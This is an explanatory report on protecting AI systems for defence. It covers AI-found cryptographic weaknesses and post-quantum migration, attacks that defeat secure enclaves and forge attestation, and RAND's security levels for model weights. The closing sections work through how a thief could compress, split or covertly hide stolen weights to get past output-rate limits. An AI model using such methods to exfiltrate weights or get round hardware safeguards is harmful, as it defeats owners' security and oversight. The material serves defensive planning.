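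A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice papers, which many readers had assumed were its subject (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, carried by Hindustan Times). OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of an effort with the government to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

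| Finding | What it affects | Is the method public? | Practical danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | A candidate standard, since withdrawn | Yes | None, because nobody had deployed it |
| AES, July | 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128 | Yes | None for the full cipher |
| Lattice papers, 30 November | Problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on quantum computers | Yes | None at real key sizes |
| Separate findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed 5 December | Unnamed cryptography in current use | No | Not immediate and widespread, according to the government |

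The companies did not name the affected methods. Since they recommend post-quantum standards, the weaknesses probably lie in the older methods for key agreement and signatures. Several cryptographers have pointed to the elliptic curve P-256. According to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, Google announced on 4 December that its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning from mid-March on sites whose certificates depend on P-256, and Mozilla said it was also moving away from the curve. Just over half of the website certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key.

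This is still a guess, and Mozilla said it had no inside information about the discoveries. For *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) consulted security experts, who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but also advised moving quickly. If P-256 is the problem, US national security systems should be less exposed than the web, because the NSA removed it from its recommendations in 2015, but suppliers' and contractors' ordinary networks may still use it.

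The public also does not know whether the secret attacks need a quantum computer. If they work on ordinary computers, an enemy who finds the same weakness could decrypt old recordings of encrypted traffic without waiting for a quantum computer.

Outsiders have to take it largely on trust that the findings exist and are serious. Both companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models, but the government agencies learned the details and acted on them. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive said he had been briefed and called it "a big deal". On 2 December Cloudflare, Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle joined the two AI companies in a public call to migrate.

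Google had shown in March that a company can offer better evidence without showing attackers how to carry out the attack. It published an estimate of the resources a quantum computer would need to break the elliptic curves used in cryptocurrencies, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the secret behind it. Sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) explains that Google used the proof to withhold the design of its quantum circuits. Such a proof is easier to construct for a program whose steps can be counted than for a long mathematical argument.

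Supporters of the research argue that ending it would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that early warning gives defenders time. The argument is reasonable, but a company that stores such a finding is an attractive target until the migration is complete. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of someone stealing the new methods from the laboratories. A thief would then not need a model capable of discovering them.

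### Using old and new methods together

A hybrid key agreement runs an old method, such as an elliptic-curve exchange, alongside a post-quantum one, such as ML-KEM. The two ends feed both shared secrets into a hash and use the result as their key, so someone who recovers only one of the secrets still doesn't have the key. According to Cloudflare, a typical ML-KEM exchange takes 2,272 bytes and an elliptic-curve exchange 64, so adding the elliptic curve increases the data exchanged by less than 3%.

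Suppose each method has a 10% chance of falling to an ordinary computer within 20 years. If the two chances are independent, the risk that both fall is 1%. But one AI model that is good at mathematics might break both. If a fifth of the risk has such a common cause, the formula from the discussion of layers gives

0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

A hybrid of this kind has only one working layer against a large quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm breaks the elliptic-curve layer. Two working layers would require two post-quantum methods based on different mathematics. NIST chose HQC for this purpose in March 2025. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, and its final standard is expected in 2027 (bedwards, *Cryptography & Security*).

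Hybrids also protect against some programming mistakes. On his cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argues that users need secure software as well as sound mathematics, and that new post-quantum programs have had serious bugs. He therefore recommends keeping elliptic curves alongside them. If a bug leaks only the ML-KEM secret, the elliptic-curve secret remains intact, but a bug that lets an intruder take over the whole program defeats both. Anthropic reports that Mythos had earlier found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries.

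### What to replace first

iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* summarises an NSA advisory whose first step is to inventory where an organisation uses cryptography. This is hard because encryption and signatures are embedded in Wi-Fi equipment, identity cards, software updates and remote logins. An AI system for missile warning might use one library to encrypt sensor feeds, another to check its weights and a third inside a network card.

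One of the quickest improvements is to upgrade servers to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures websites and many other connections. The hybrid methods the NSA refers to work only with that version. Operators should also switch off the weaker old options, because an attacker who controls the network might otherwise use a downgrade attack to trick both ends into using one of them.

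Replacing signatures takes longer because the owner has to create new certificate authorities, reissue certificates and sign software again. Owners should isolate and monitor equipment that cannot be upgraded, and they need a plan for reducing the risk. A server that sends launch recordings to a training centre might be upgraded early, since the upgrade is easy and the data stays sensitive for years.

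New hardware is also urgent, because flaws in how it checks software updates can be hard to repair later. Many devices contain a *root of trust*, a key or piece of code built into a chip that checks the signature on each update. An attacker who can forge that signature can install their own software. Another update can't reliably fix this, because the device checks it with the same broken method. A warning radar bought in 2027 may remain in service into the 2050s, so the signature method chosen at purchase can matter more than any later setting.

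The NSA also wants equipment to have cryptographic agility, meaning its owner can replace one algorithm with another without redesigning the system. This requires messages to identify the algorithm in use, programs to accept different key lengths, and processors to have spare speed and memory for larger keys. Agility also adds code and options that an attacker can exploit, including by forcing the system to use a weaker algorithm, so systems must strictly control who can switch algorithms.

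New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). An executive order has moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to migrate their own systems by the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner. Britain gives large organisations until 2028 to have a plan and until 2035 to finish, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Allied forces that share sensor data could therefore have different levels of protection for several years, and an enemy would record traffic on the link that migrates last.

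### Whether to rely on lattices

The NSA requires ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the highest settings of the two lattice standards, at all classification levels. Anthropic's November papers raise the question of whether armed forces should spend years moving to lattice cryptography when its long-term strength is in doubt.

The case for waiting is that new methods sometimes fail and a second migration would be expensive. HAWK passed two rounds of human review before 60 hours of work with an AI model halved its effective key length. An attack run on a laptop completely broke SIKE, another former NIST candidate, in an hour. Neither had been studied as much as ML-KEM, but the speed at which AI found new attacks in 2026 made a method's past resistance to attack a weaker guide to its future security.

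Delaying the move to lattice-based encryption would leave traffic protected by more vulnerable methods. CIRG points out that a quantum computer could break today's elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack on lattices requires, and the secret findings probably weaken some of these older methods further. For key agreement, a hybrid of the two largely resolves the concern about lattices, because if they fail, the elliptic curve still protects the traffic as well as it does now. Doubt about lattices is therefore a reason to keep the elliptic curve in the hybrid, not to delay the move.

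The highest settings also help against gradual progress in attacks. If a new attack halved the exponent, as happened with HAWK, a method that now takes 2²⁵⁶ steps to break would still take 2¹²⁸, which is out of reach. A method that now takes 2¹²⁸ steps would take only 2⁶⁴, which a state with large computers could manage. No setting protects against a discovery that makes the whole family easy to break.

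Anthropic says it tested whether its attack could threaten widely deployed systems and found that it could not. This is evidence in favour of ML-KEM, but it is hard to weigh without knowing how hard Anthropic tried. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Companies have less reason to publicise failed attacks than successful ones, although the failures would be more useful to someone choosing a standard.

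The doubts matter more for signatures in hardware, because a bad choice may last as long as the chip. Hash-based signatures are an alternative that relies only on the strength of a hash function, not on lattices. Those in NIST's SLH-DSA standard are about 8,000 to 50,000 bytes long, compared with roughly 4,600 for ML-DSA-87. The larger size is a nuisance for a website that signs every connection but hardly matters for a radar that receives a few updates a year. The first version of the NSA's suite, published in 2022, already accepted hash-based signatures for firmware. Hash-based signatures cannot establish keys, so they do not replace ML-KEM.

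Some military radios may be too slow for lattice-based key exchange. On a link that carries 300 bits per second, an ML-KEM-1024 exchange takes about 84 seconds, compared with less than two for an elliptic curve exchange. Crews could agree on keys hours before they need them, unless the link works in only one direction. A submarine that listens without transmitting cannot take part in a key agreement, so it needs keys delivered in advance. Using such keys with AES-256 does not rely on any of the mathematical problems that these discoveries put in doubt.

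Delivered keys are hard to manage at scale. If each pair among 1,000 radios had its own key, the force would need 499,500 keys. In *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, posted in a NIST discussion forum, Preuß Mattsson predicts that banning elliptic curves without a small enough replacement would lead to more keys shared by whole groups of devices. An enemy who captured one radio could then read the whole group's traffic.

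## Physical attacks on secure enclaves

While a model runs, its weights, the queries and the answers sit unencrypted in the server's memory. Anyone who controls the operating system can copy them. A technician with the right equipment can also copy them, because the memory is on separate modules that plug into the circuit board.

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine while computing on it. Manufacturers also use the terms "trusted execution environment" and "confidential computing". An Ars Technica report quoted in Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists AI, finance and defence contractors among the users. This does not mean that any missile warning system relies on an enclave, but armed forces that rent servers for a planning assistant would use the same few makes of chip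 as companies that protect frontier models.

### What an enclave does

The processor encrypts data it writes to the enclave's memory, using a key that stays on the chip, and decrypts the data when reading it back. It also blocks other programs, including the operating system, from that memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the newer designs (Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA) put a whole virtual machine inside the enclave. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, and several customers' virtual machines can share one server. Intel's older design, SGX, is still in use.

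Attestation gives a customer evidence that an enclave exists before the customer sends it secrets. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software and signs the hash with an attestation key derived from a secret built into the chip. The manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. The customer's own computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. It releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks pass.

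Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A backdoor in a model still works inside an enclave, and approved software can expose every query by writing it to an unencrypted log.

### One query, from laptop to answer

Suppose an analyst asks a planning assistant on a rented server to summarise a secret document. The server has an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two chips form one protected area. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, each chip produces a signed report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both reports pass verification. The model's owner then sends the key for the weights.

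The analyst's laptop also checks the reports and agrees on an encryption key with the software in the enclave. If the encrypted connection ended at the entry to the operator's network instead, the operator could read everything. The software decrypts the question inside the enclave and passes it to the GPU over an encrypted link. The answer returns by the same route.

| Where the question is | What the server's operator sees | Who can read the text |
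|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Nothing | The analyst, and anyone who has taken over the laptop |
| Network | Encrypted data, its size and timing | Nobody on the way |
| Main processor and its memory | Encrypted memory | The approved software |
| Link to the GPU | Encrypted traffic | Nobody on the way |
| GPU | How busy the chip is | The approved software, which runs the model |

The operator can still switch the server off. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme that uses secure enclaves to prove facts about a model, leaves denial of service out of its threat model. A bank can tolerate an outage, but a warning centre needs a second server at another site.

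Large models raise a further problem because they need several GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can verify the main processor and the GPUs' confidential mode, but cannot yet verify the program and routing tables that control the switches between the GPUs. Confidential mode slows models modestly. On Nvidia's previous generation of chips, models ran at close to normal speed when most of the work was arithmetic, and slowed more when they had to move a lot of data between the processor and the GPU.

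### The attacks of autumn 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. Everything the processor stores in that module passes through the board.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory type | Enclaves affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Attestation key stolen |
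| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Protected memory read or altered |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 (current servers) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation and signing keys stolen |

An earlier estimate put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. The WireTap team extracted a key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the core of the operating system.

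All the teams exploited the way the processors use AES, the cipher that encrypts the memory, without breaking the cipher itself. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose a warning program keeps its status at a fixed address, where "quiet" is always encrypted as 8F3A and "launch" as 27C4. An eavesdropper who sees 8F3A all week and 27C4 during an announced missile test can follow the status from then on without the key. Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions to work out signing keys. This was possible because the signing program reads certain values from memory in an order that depends on the secret key.

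Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. KU Leuven, whose researchers built the attack with colleagues in Birmingham, reports that it leaves no trace. DDR5 servers are immune to this particular attack.

The theft of an attestation key does the most damage, because the thief can then sign a report for an enclave that does not exist. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they could read a customer's data and return wrong output while the attestation still appeared to succeed. A hostile state could use such an attack on a planning assistant to collect the staff's questions and write the answers. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs outside any enclave. They presented a genuine report from a different computer's GPU as their own, without having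 to break the GPU. The stolen Intel key let them forge the part that should have tied the GPU to the Intel processor.

### Why the manufacturers will not fix them

Intel and AMD both replied that their enclaves are not meant to stop physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel pointed out that it had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and did not assign WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. But it recommended an optional integrity mode on newer processors, which helps against attacks that redirect addresses.

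The manufacturers disclosed the limits, but customers buy confidential computing largely to protect their data from the company that runs the server, and that company has physical access to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about blockchain projects that accept machines from anyone, anywhere, as long as the attestation is valid.

A repair would require new chips, since Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. Its earlier enclaves for personal computers used a stronger method that varied the encryption with every write. That method did not scale well to server enclaves, which were meant to raise the memory limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

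### Newer attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses an interposer board to change the memory contents of current DDR5 servers. The board makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the processor later reads the old value, which still decrypts correctly. Someone has to visit the server once to install the board, but the rest runs in software. The paper puts the cost of parts at $159.

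Server enclaves lack *freshness*, a guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it. A hash tree like the one for image files could provide it, with the root stored inside the processor, but the processor would have to update the tree with every write. With 64-byte memory blocks, a binary tree over 512 megabytes has 23 levels, and one over a terabyte has 34. Wider trees and temporary storage on the chip reduce the work but don't eliminate it, and programs read and write memory constantly.

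On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's virtual machine into a debugging mode, copied its memory and then restored the original setting. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They also started their own virtual machine and gave it the hash of approved software, so it passed attestation regardless of what it contained. Intel's stronger integrity mode stops the debugging attack but not the forged attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's enclaves is more limited and that both companies again put the attack outside their threat models.

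Other attacks from 2026 need no physical access, only control of the server's software, which enclaves are supposed to withstand. Several target AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one of these, called Fabricked, in April. It misdirects data inside the processor during start-up, after which a malicious operator can read and alter protected memory. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack from September, in which AMD's security processor passes its start-up checks even though the crucial protections were never set up.

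Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, targeted the secret from which an AMD chip derives its attestation keys. AMD's design is meant to limit the damage from flaws in old firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. In simplified form, the chip hashes a root secret repeatedly, giving firmware version 10 the value after 245 hashes and version 11 the value after 244. Version 11 can compute version 10's value by hashing once more, but version 10 cannot reverse the hash to get version 11's, so an intruder who breaks old firmware cannot pass it off as new.

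Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked reading of the root secret but not writing to related settings, and used this to recover the secret. With that secret, an attacker can compute the value for every firmware version, so updating the firmware no longer restores trust in that chip. They demonstrated this only on Milan, the first generation of AMD servers with SEV-SNP.

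Intel's TDX also had software problems. In February, Intel (2026) released firmware updates for flaws that it rated high in severity. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which a malicious operator infers secrets from timing and the use of shared hardware. Intel advises programmers to write software whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets, which is feasible for a small encryption routine but harder for a complete AI assistant.

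There is less evidence that the GPUs themselves are vulnerable. *PAGE404* (2026) breaks the isolation between customers who share one Nvidia Grace Hopper chip, but its reviewers noted that it did not recover a language model's inputs or outputs.

### A guarded data centre and a rented cloud

In a data centre that a defence ministry runs itself, an interposer attack requires someone to carry a board past the guards and open a server. AI does not help much with this, although an AI agent can search for flaws in enclave software around the clock. An enclave remains useful there because it can stop a remote intruder who has taken over the operating system, provided the firmware is up to date.

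But the guards protect only the servers in their building. Suppose the ministry has 500 servers, and its computer releases the weights to any genuine Intel processor with a valid attestation report. An enemy can buy such a processor, extract its key in a laboratory and use the key to request the weights over the network. The ministry can prevent this by accepting only its own 500 chips. In Sakurai's method, the owner signs each chip's unique number, which is then compared with the number in the attestation report. The check takes about five milliseconds, and an owner can withdraw its approval of a stolen server without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors.

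A list of approved chips does not help if an enemy extracted a chip's key before delivery, because the server in the guarded room would still have a valid entry on the list. Sakurai suggests resetting such secrets when a machine arrives, but a reset probably could not replace a root secret that the factory built permanently into the chip. An administrator with both the passwords and access to the racks can also defeat the guards and the enclave together, so it makes sense to give these two kinds of access to different people.

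In a rented cloud, the provider controls the building and compiles the list of approved chips. The list protects customers against outsiders who pretend to be the provider, but not against the provider's own technicians or a government that orders the provider to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues name both as possible attackers. An enclave makes an attack harder because they can't just copy the memory with an administrator's command, but the parts for an interposer are inexpensive and its designs are public. A customer who would not trust the provider with unencrypted weights should therefore not rely on an enclave alone. For military models, this favours a domestic provider or servers that the armed forces own.

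### A drone in enemy hands

An enemy that captures a drone or overruns an unattended radar station can examine the hardware in a laboratory for months. *YAVIN* (2026) lists ways to attack data that has left a processor, including tapping the memory connections, tampering with them, and the cold-boot attack, in which someone reads the memory chips shortly after the power goes off, before their contents fade.

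Tamper-resistant casings are a long-established defence against physical attacks. In a common design, a fine mesh of wires surrounds the circuit board, and hard resin covers both. A monitor with its own battery keeps a current running through the mesh. Drilling or prising changes the current, and the monitor immediately erases the keys. Other sensors detect unusual voltages and extreme cold, which makes memory chips retain their contents longer. The highest level of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for encryption equipment, requires a device to erase its keys when it detects a break-in from any side.

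The monitor erases keys because erasing the model would take too long. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each fills 14 gigabytes, while an AES-256 key is 32 bytes long. If everything else is encrypted, destroying the key makes the model useless. Erasing the key also prevents the captors from switching the drone on again and testing decoys on its image classifier.

Sealing hardware in resin works best for a small chip that only stores keys. A powerful AI processor gets hot, and resin traps heat, so engineers may seal the key chip and leave the processor outside. The key then has to travel to the processor whenever the drone is running, and an enemy who captures the drone with its power on can attack the key there. The casing therefore has to protect the processor and memory as well, or the drone has to erase its keys as soon as it detects that it is going down.

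A sensitive trigger causes false alarms. If each casing wrongly erased its keys once in ten years on average (an invented figure), 20 of 200 field stations would stop working each year until somebody brought new keys. An enemy could also blind a station by heating or shaking it to set off the sensors. These risks are usually acceptable for a reconnaissance drone, since losing one flight is better than giving away the model. For a missile warning radar, losing the keys and shutting down during a crisis could be worse than leaking secrets.

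Planners can also limit what an enemy can capture. A drone can carry a small classifier trained for its mission instead of a general-purpose model, and its keys can be set to expire within a day. Headquarters should revoke a missing drone's certificates so that the enemy cannot use it to log in to the network.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption avoids the need for trusted hardware by letting a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it cannot decrypt. A toy version, far too weak for real use, shows how. The secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a digit, add a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,009, so that 3 might become 3 + 20 + 5,045 = 5,068, and 2 might become 2 + 40 + 7,063 = 7,105. To decrypt, divide by 1,009, take the remainder and keep its last digit. The server, which doesn't have the key, can add and multiply the encrypted numbers:

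5,068 + 7,105 = 12,173, with remainder 65, which decrypts to 5

5,068 × 7,105 = 36,008,140, with remainder 966, which decrypts to 6

Both answers are right. But the random part, or noise, grows with every step, and 966 is already close to the limit of 1,009. If the server multiplies the product by the encrypted 3 again, the remainder is 20 and the result decrypts to 0 instead of 8, the last digit of 18. Real schemes use far larger numbers and regularly refresh the encrypted values to reduce the noise. This refreshing takes most of the computing time in many applications. Neural networks also contain steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which the server has to approximate with many additions and multiplications.

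Running a model on encrypted data is very slow. In *THOR* (2024), Moon, Yoo and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU to run BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, on a 128-token text. Without encryption, this takes around a hundredth of a second, so encryption makes it roughly 60,000 times slower. At that rate, a missile classifier that normally answers in five milliseconds would need five minutes, out of a warning time of perhaps 15 to 30 minutes. Better software and special chips are reducing the delay, which may already be tolerable for a small model that checks maintenance records overnight.

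An enclave, by comparison, runs at nearly full speed, but its security depends on the chip's manufacturer and on whoever can touch the server. The security of homomorphic encryption depends on mathematics, although the common schemes use structured lattices, and Anthropic's November papers raised long-term doubts about that family. Homomorphic encryption also keeps data secret without proving that the server did the right calculation. A hostile operator could run a different model and return its encrypted answer, and the customer would need a separate proof to detect this. Homomorphic encryption would not help a captured drone, because a drone that acts on its own must carry the key to decrypt the result.

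## Security levels against the theft of model weights

A thief can steal a model's weights by tapping the memory of the server that runs it, bribing an administrator, copying a forgotten backup or tricking an employee into revealing a password. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 such attack vectors, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. The study also introduced the scale from SL1 to SL5 that people now use to describe how well an AI company protects its weights.

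A model's weights hold the result of an expensive training run and are easy to copy. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief could run the stolen weights without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

### Attackers and levels

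RAND's researchers searched published cases and interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI companies. They sorted the attack vectors they found into nine categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a bug that the company has not yet patched |
| Misusing existing logins | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
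| Undermining the access control system | Exploiting a flaw in how the login system encrypts data |
| Bypassing the main defences | Copying a less well-protected backup |
| Attacks specific to AI | Exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | Tampering with equipment that the company buys |
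| Human intelligence | Blackmailing an employee |

The study also describes five classes of attacker. Each security level should stop one class and all weaker ones, and it also requires the measures of the lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
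| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced isolation, some measures not yet feasible |

RAND's security levels cover only theft, not the poisoning of training data, so a company could in principle protect its weights at SL5 and still have a backdoor in its model.

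### What the odds mean

Attackers' chances of success vary widely. In a press release about the study, RAND (2024) puts the chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software at less than 20% for an amateur and more than 80% for the most capable state.

These figures are rounded expert opinions, and they assume a victim with only SL1 protection. They also count an attack as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if he needs other attacks to finish the job. Suppose a theft takes four independent steps, and an amateur has a 20% chance at each and a state 80%:

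amateur: 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%

state: 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, or 41%

A fourfold difference at each step becomes a 256-fold difference over the whole theft. Small improvements multiply in the same way, so an AI agent that doubled the amateur's chance at each step to 40% would raise his chance of completing the theft sixteenfold, to 2.6%. The experts gave their estimates by 2024, when AI agents were much weaker, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially.

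The estimates for states are less reliable than those for amateurs. The experts disagreed much more about what the strongest attackers can do, and several told RAND that most highly resourced state operations never become public. The experts agreed that the odds for AI-specific attacks, including the one in this example, were very uncertain.

### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance, not as a complete standard. In August 2026 it published a much more detailed version for the middle of the scale, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which sets out 262 controls. RAND estimates that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

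In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) of the non-profit SL5 Task Force set out 43 controls in ten families for the highest security level. They thank security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing. The draft adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take a long time to prepare. It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who have years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

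The company's most sensitive work takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Smaller zones within it hold the systems that use the weights directly. Thiergart and colleagues call these zones "weight enclaves", although they are parts of a network, unlike the secure enclaves inside processors. Each zone must fit inside a single facility and runs only software that has passed tests and carries a valid signature.

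Suppose a researcher wants to measure how a new training method changes a model. She enters the building through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind her. Wireless devices are forbidden, so her phone stays outside. She writes her program at a wired terminal outside the weight zone, because the draft bans interactive coding inside it. Once the program has been tested and signed, it runs in the zone, and the results come out over a link with a fixed speed limit.

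The building rules come from those for US government rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks electromagnetic emissions that a nearby spy could use to reconstruct data. The server racks that process the weights need a further 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of a signal by a factor of ten billion.

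The company assigns staff to five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a background form modelled on the government's, and those at the two highest levels also have interviews. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

Links between facilities need two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. This guards against common-cause failure, since a bug in one company's product should not affect the other's. It would help less if both devices used the same flawed chip or encryption method. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryptors.

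### Why building must start years ahead

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough to change passwords and network settings, but not to build a shielded data centre or design a chip.

Chips are probably the hardest part. The draft calls for AI processors that encrypt the data passing between them and keep the weights hidden even from the computer that controls them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of this protection. Customers must request these features before the manufacturer completes the design, because nobody can add them to a finished chip.

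Suppose, for illustration, that secure chips take three years, a building takes two and vetting staff takes one. A company that starts all three in 2026 is ready in 2029, while one that waits until 2028 for proof of the danger is ready in 2031. Spending more on the building would not make either company ready sooner, because the chips take the longest.

Building for SL5 may waste money, because a company could then find that its models don't need such protection or that the next generation of servers doesn't fit the shielded racks. It could limit the loss by paying first for designs and contracts with chip makers and deciding on construction later. These first steps still cost money, but rebuilding a data centre that lacks shielding may be very expensive.

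Armed forces start from a better position than AI companies because they already have guarded rooms, staff with security clearances and isolated networks. But they buy chips from the same manufacturers, so they have the same problem with hardware. They also can't keep the weights used by a drone or remote radar station in one well-guarded building.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The speed limit on the link out of the weight zone is meant to work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. Frontier models are very large and the text they produce is small, so a link can be fast enough for normal work but too slow for stealing the model.

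One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so the time it takes to leave is

at 1 gigabit per second: 8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours

at 1 megabit per second: 8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or 93 days.

A thief with a fast connection could copy the model weights overnight. On a slower one, the thief would have to go undetected for three months while using all the capacity, and staff would notice when their own results stopped arriving.

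A token of English text takes up about 32 bits, so 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 people or AI agents receiving 50 tokens per second each. But a public service with a million simultaneous users at that speed would need 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough bandwidth to transfer a terabyte out in 83 minutes. The limit therefore suits a model that a company or ministry uses internally. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have such models in mind, particularly those that automate AI research.

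### Compression and splitting

A thief can shrink the weights before sending them. If the terabyte consists of 500 billion 16-bit weights, rounding them to 4 bits reduces the file to 250 gigabytes and the transfer time from 93 days to 23. The stolen model would be somewhat less accurate but probably still useful. Lossless compression saves much less, because trained weights look largely random.

He can also split the file. If ten facilities each hold a copy of the model, he can take a different tenth from each.

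| Speed limit per facility | Whole terabyte | Compressed to 250 GB | Compressed and split ten ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |

The defender should therefore set one limit for all copies together and base it on the compressed size of the weights. Keeping fewer copies also helps, and RAND recommends it for other reasons. If the hardware limits the total, a thief gains nothing by splitting the file among several user accounts at one facility.

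A careful thief would hide the weights inside ordinary answers so the traffic looks normal. If he could hide one bit in every 32-bit token, he could use only 1/32 of the link's capacity. Over a 1-megabit-per-second link, the whole terabyte would take about eight years and the compressed version about two. By then the company would probably have replaced the model, though a military classifier may stay in service longer.

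Compression also requires the thief to run his own program next to the weights, which the rule on signed software should prevent. The speed limit is most useful when that rule has failed, so it would be unwise to rely on the rule when setting the limit.

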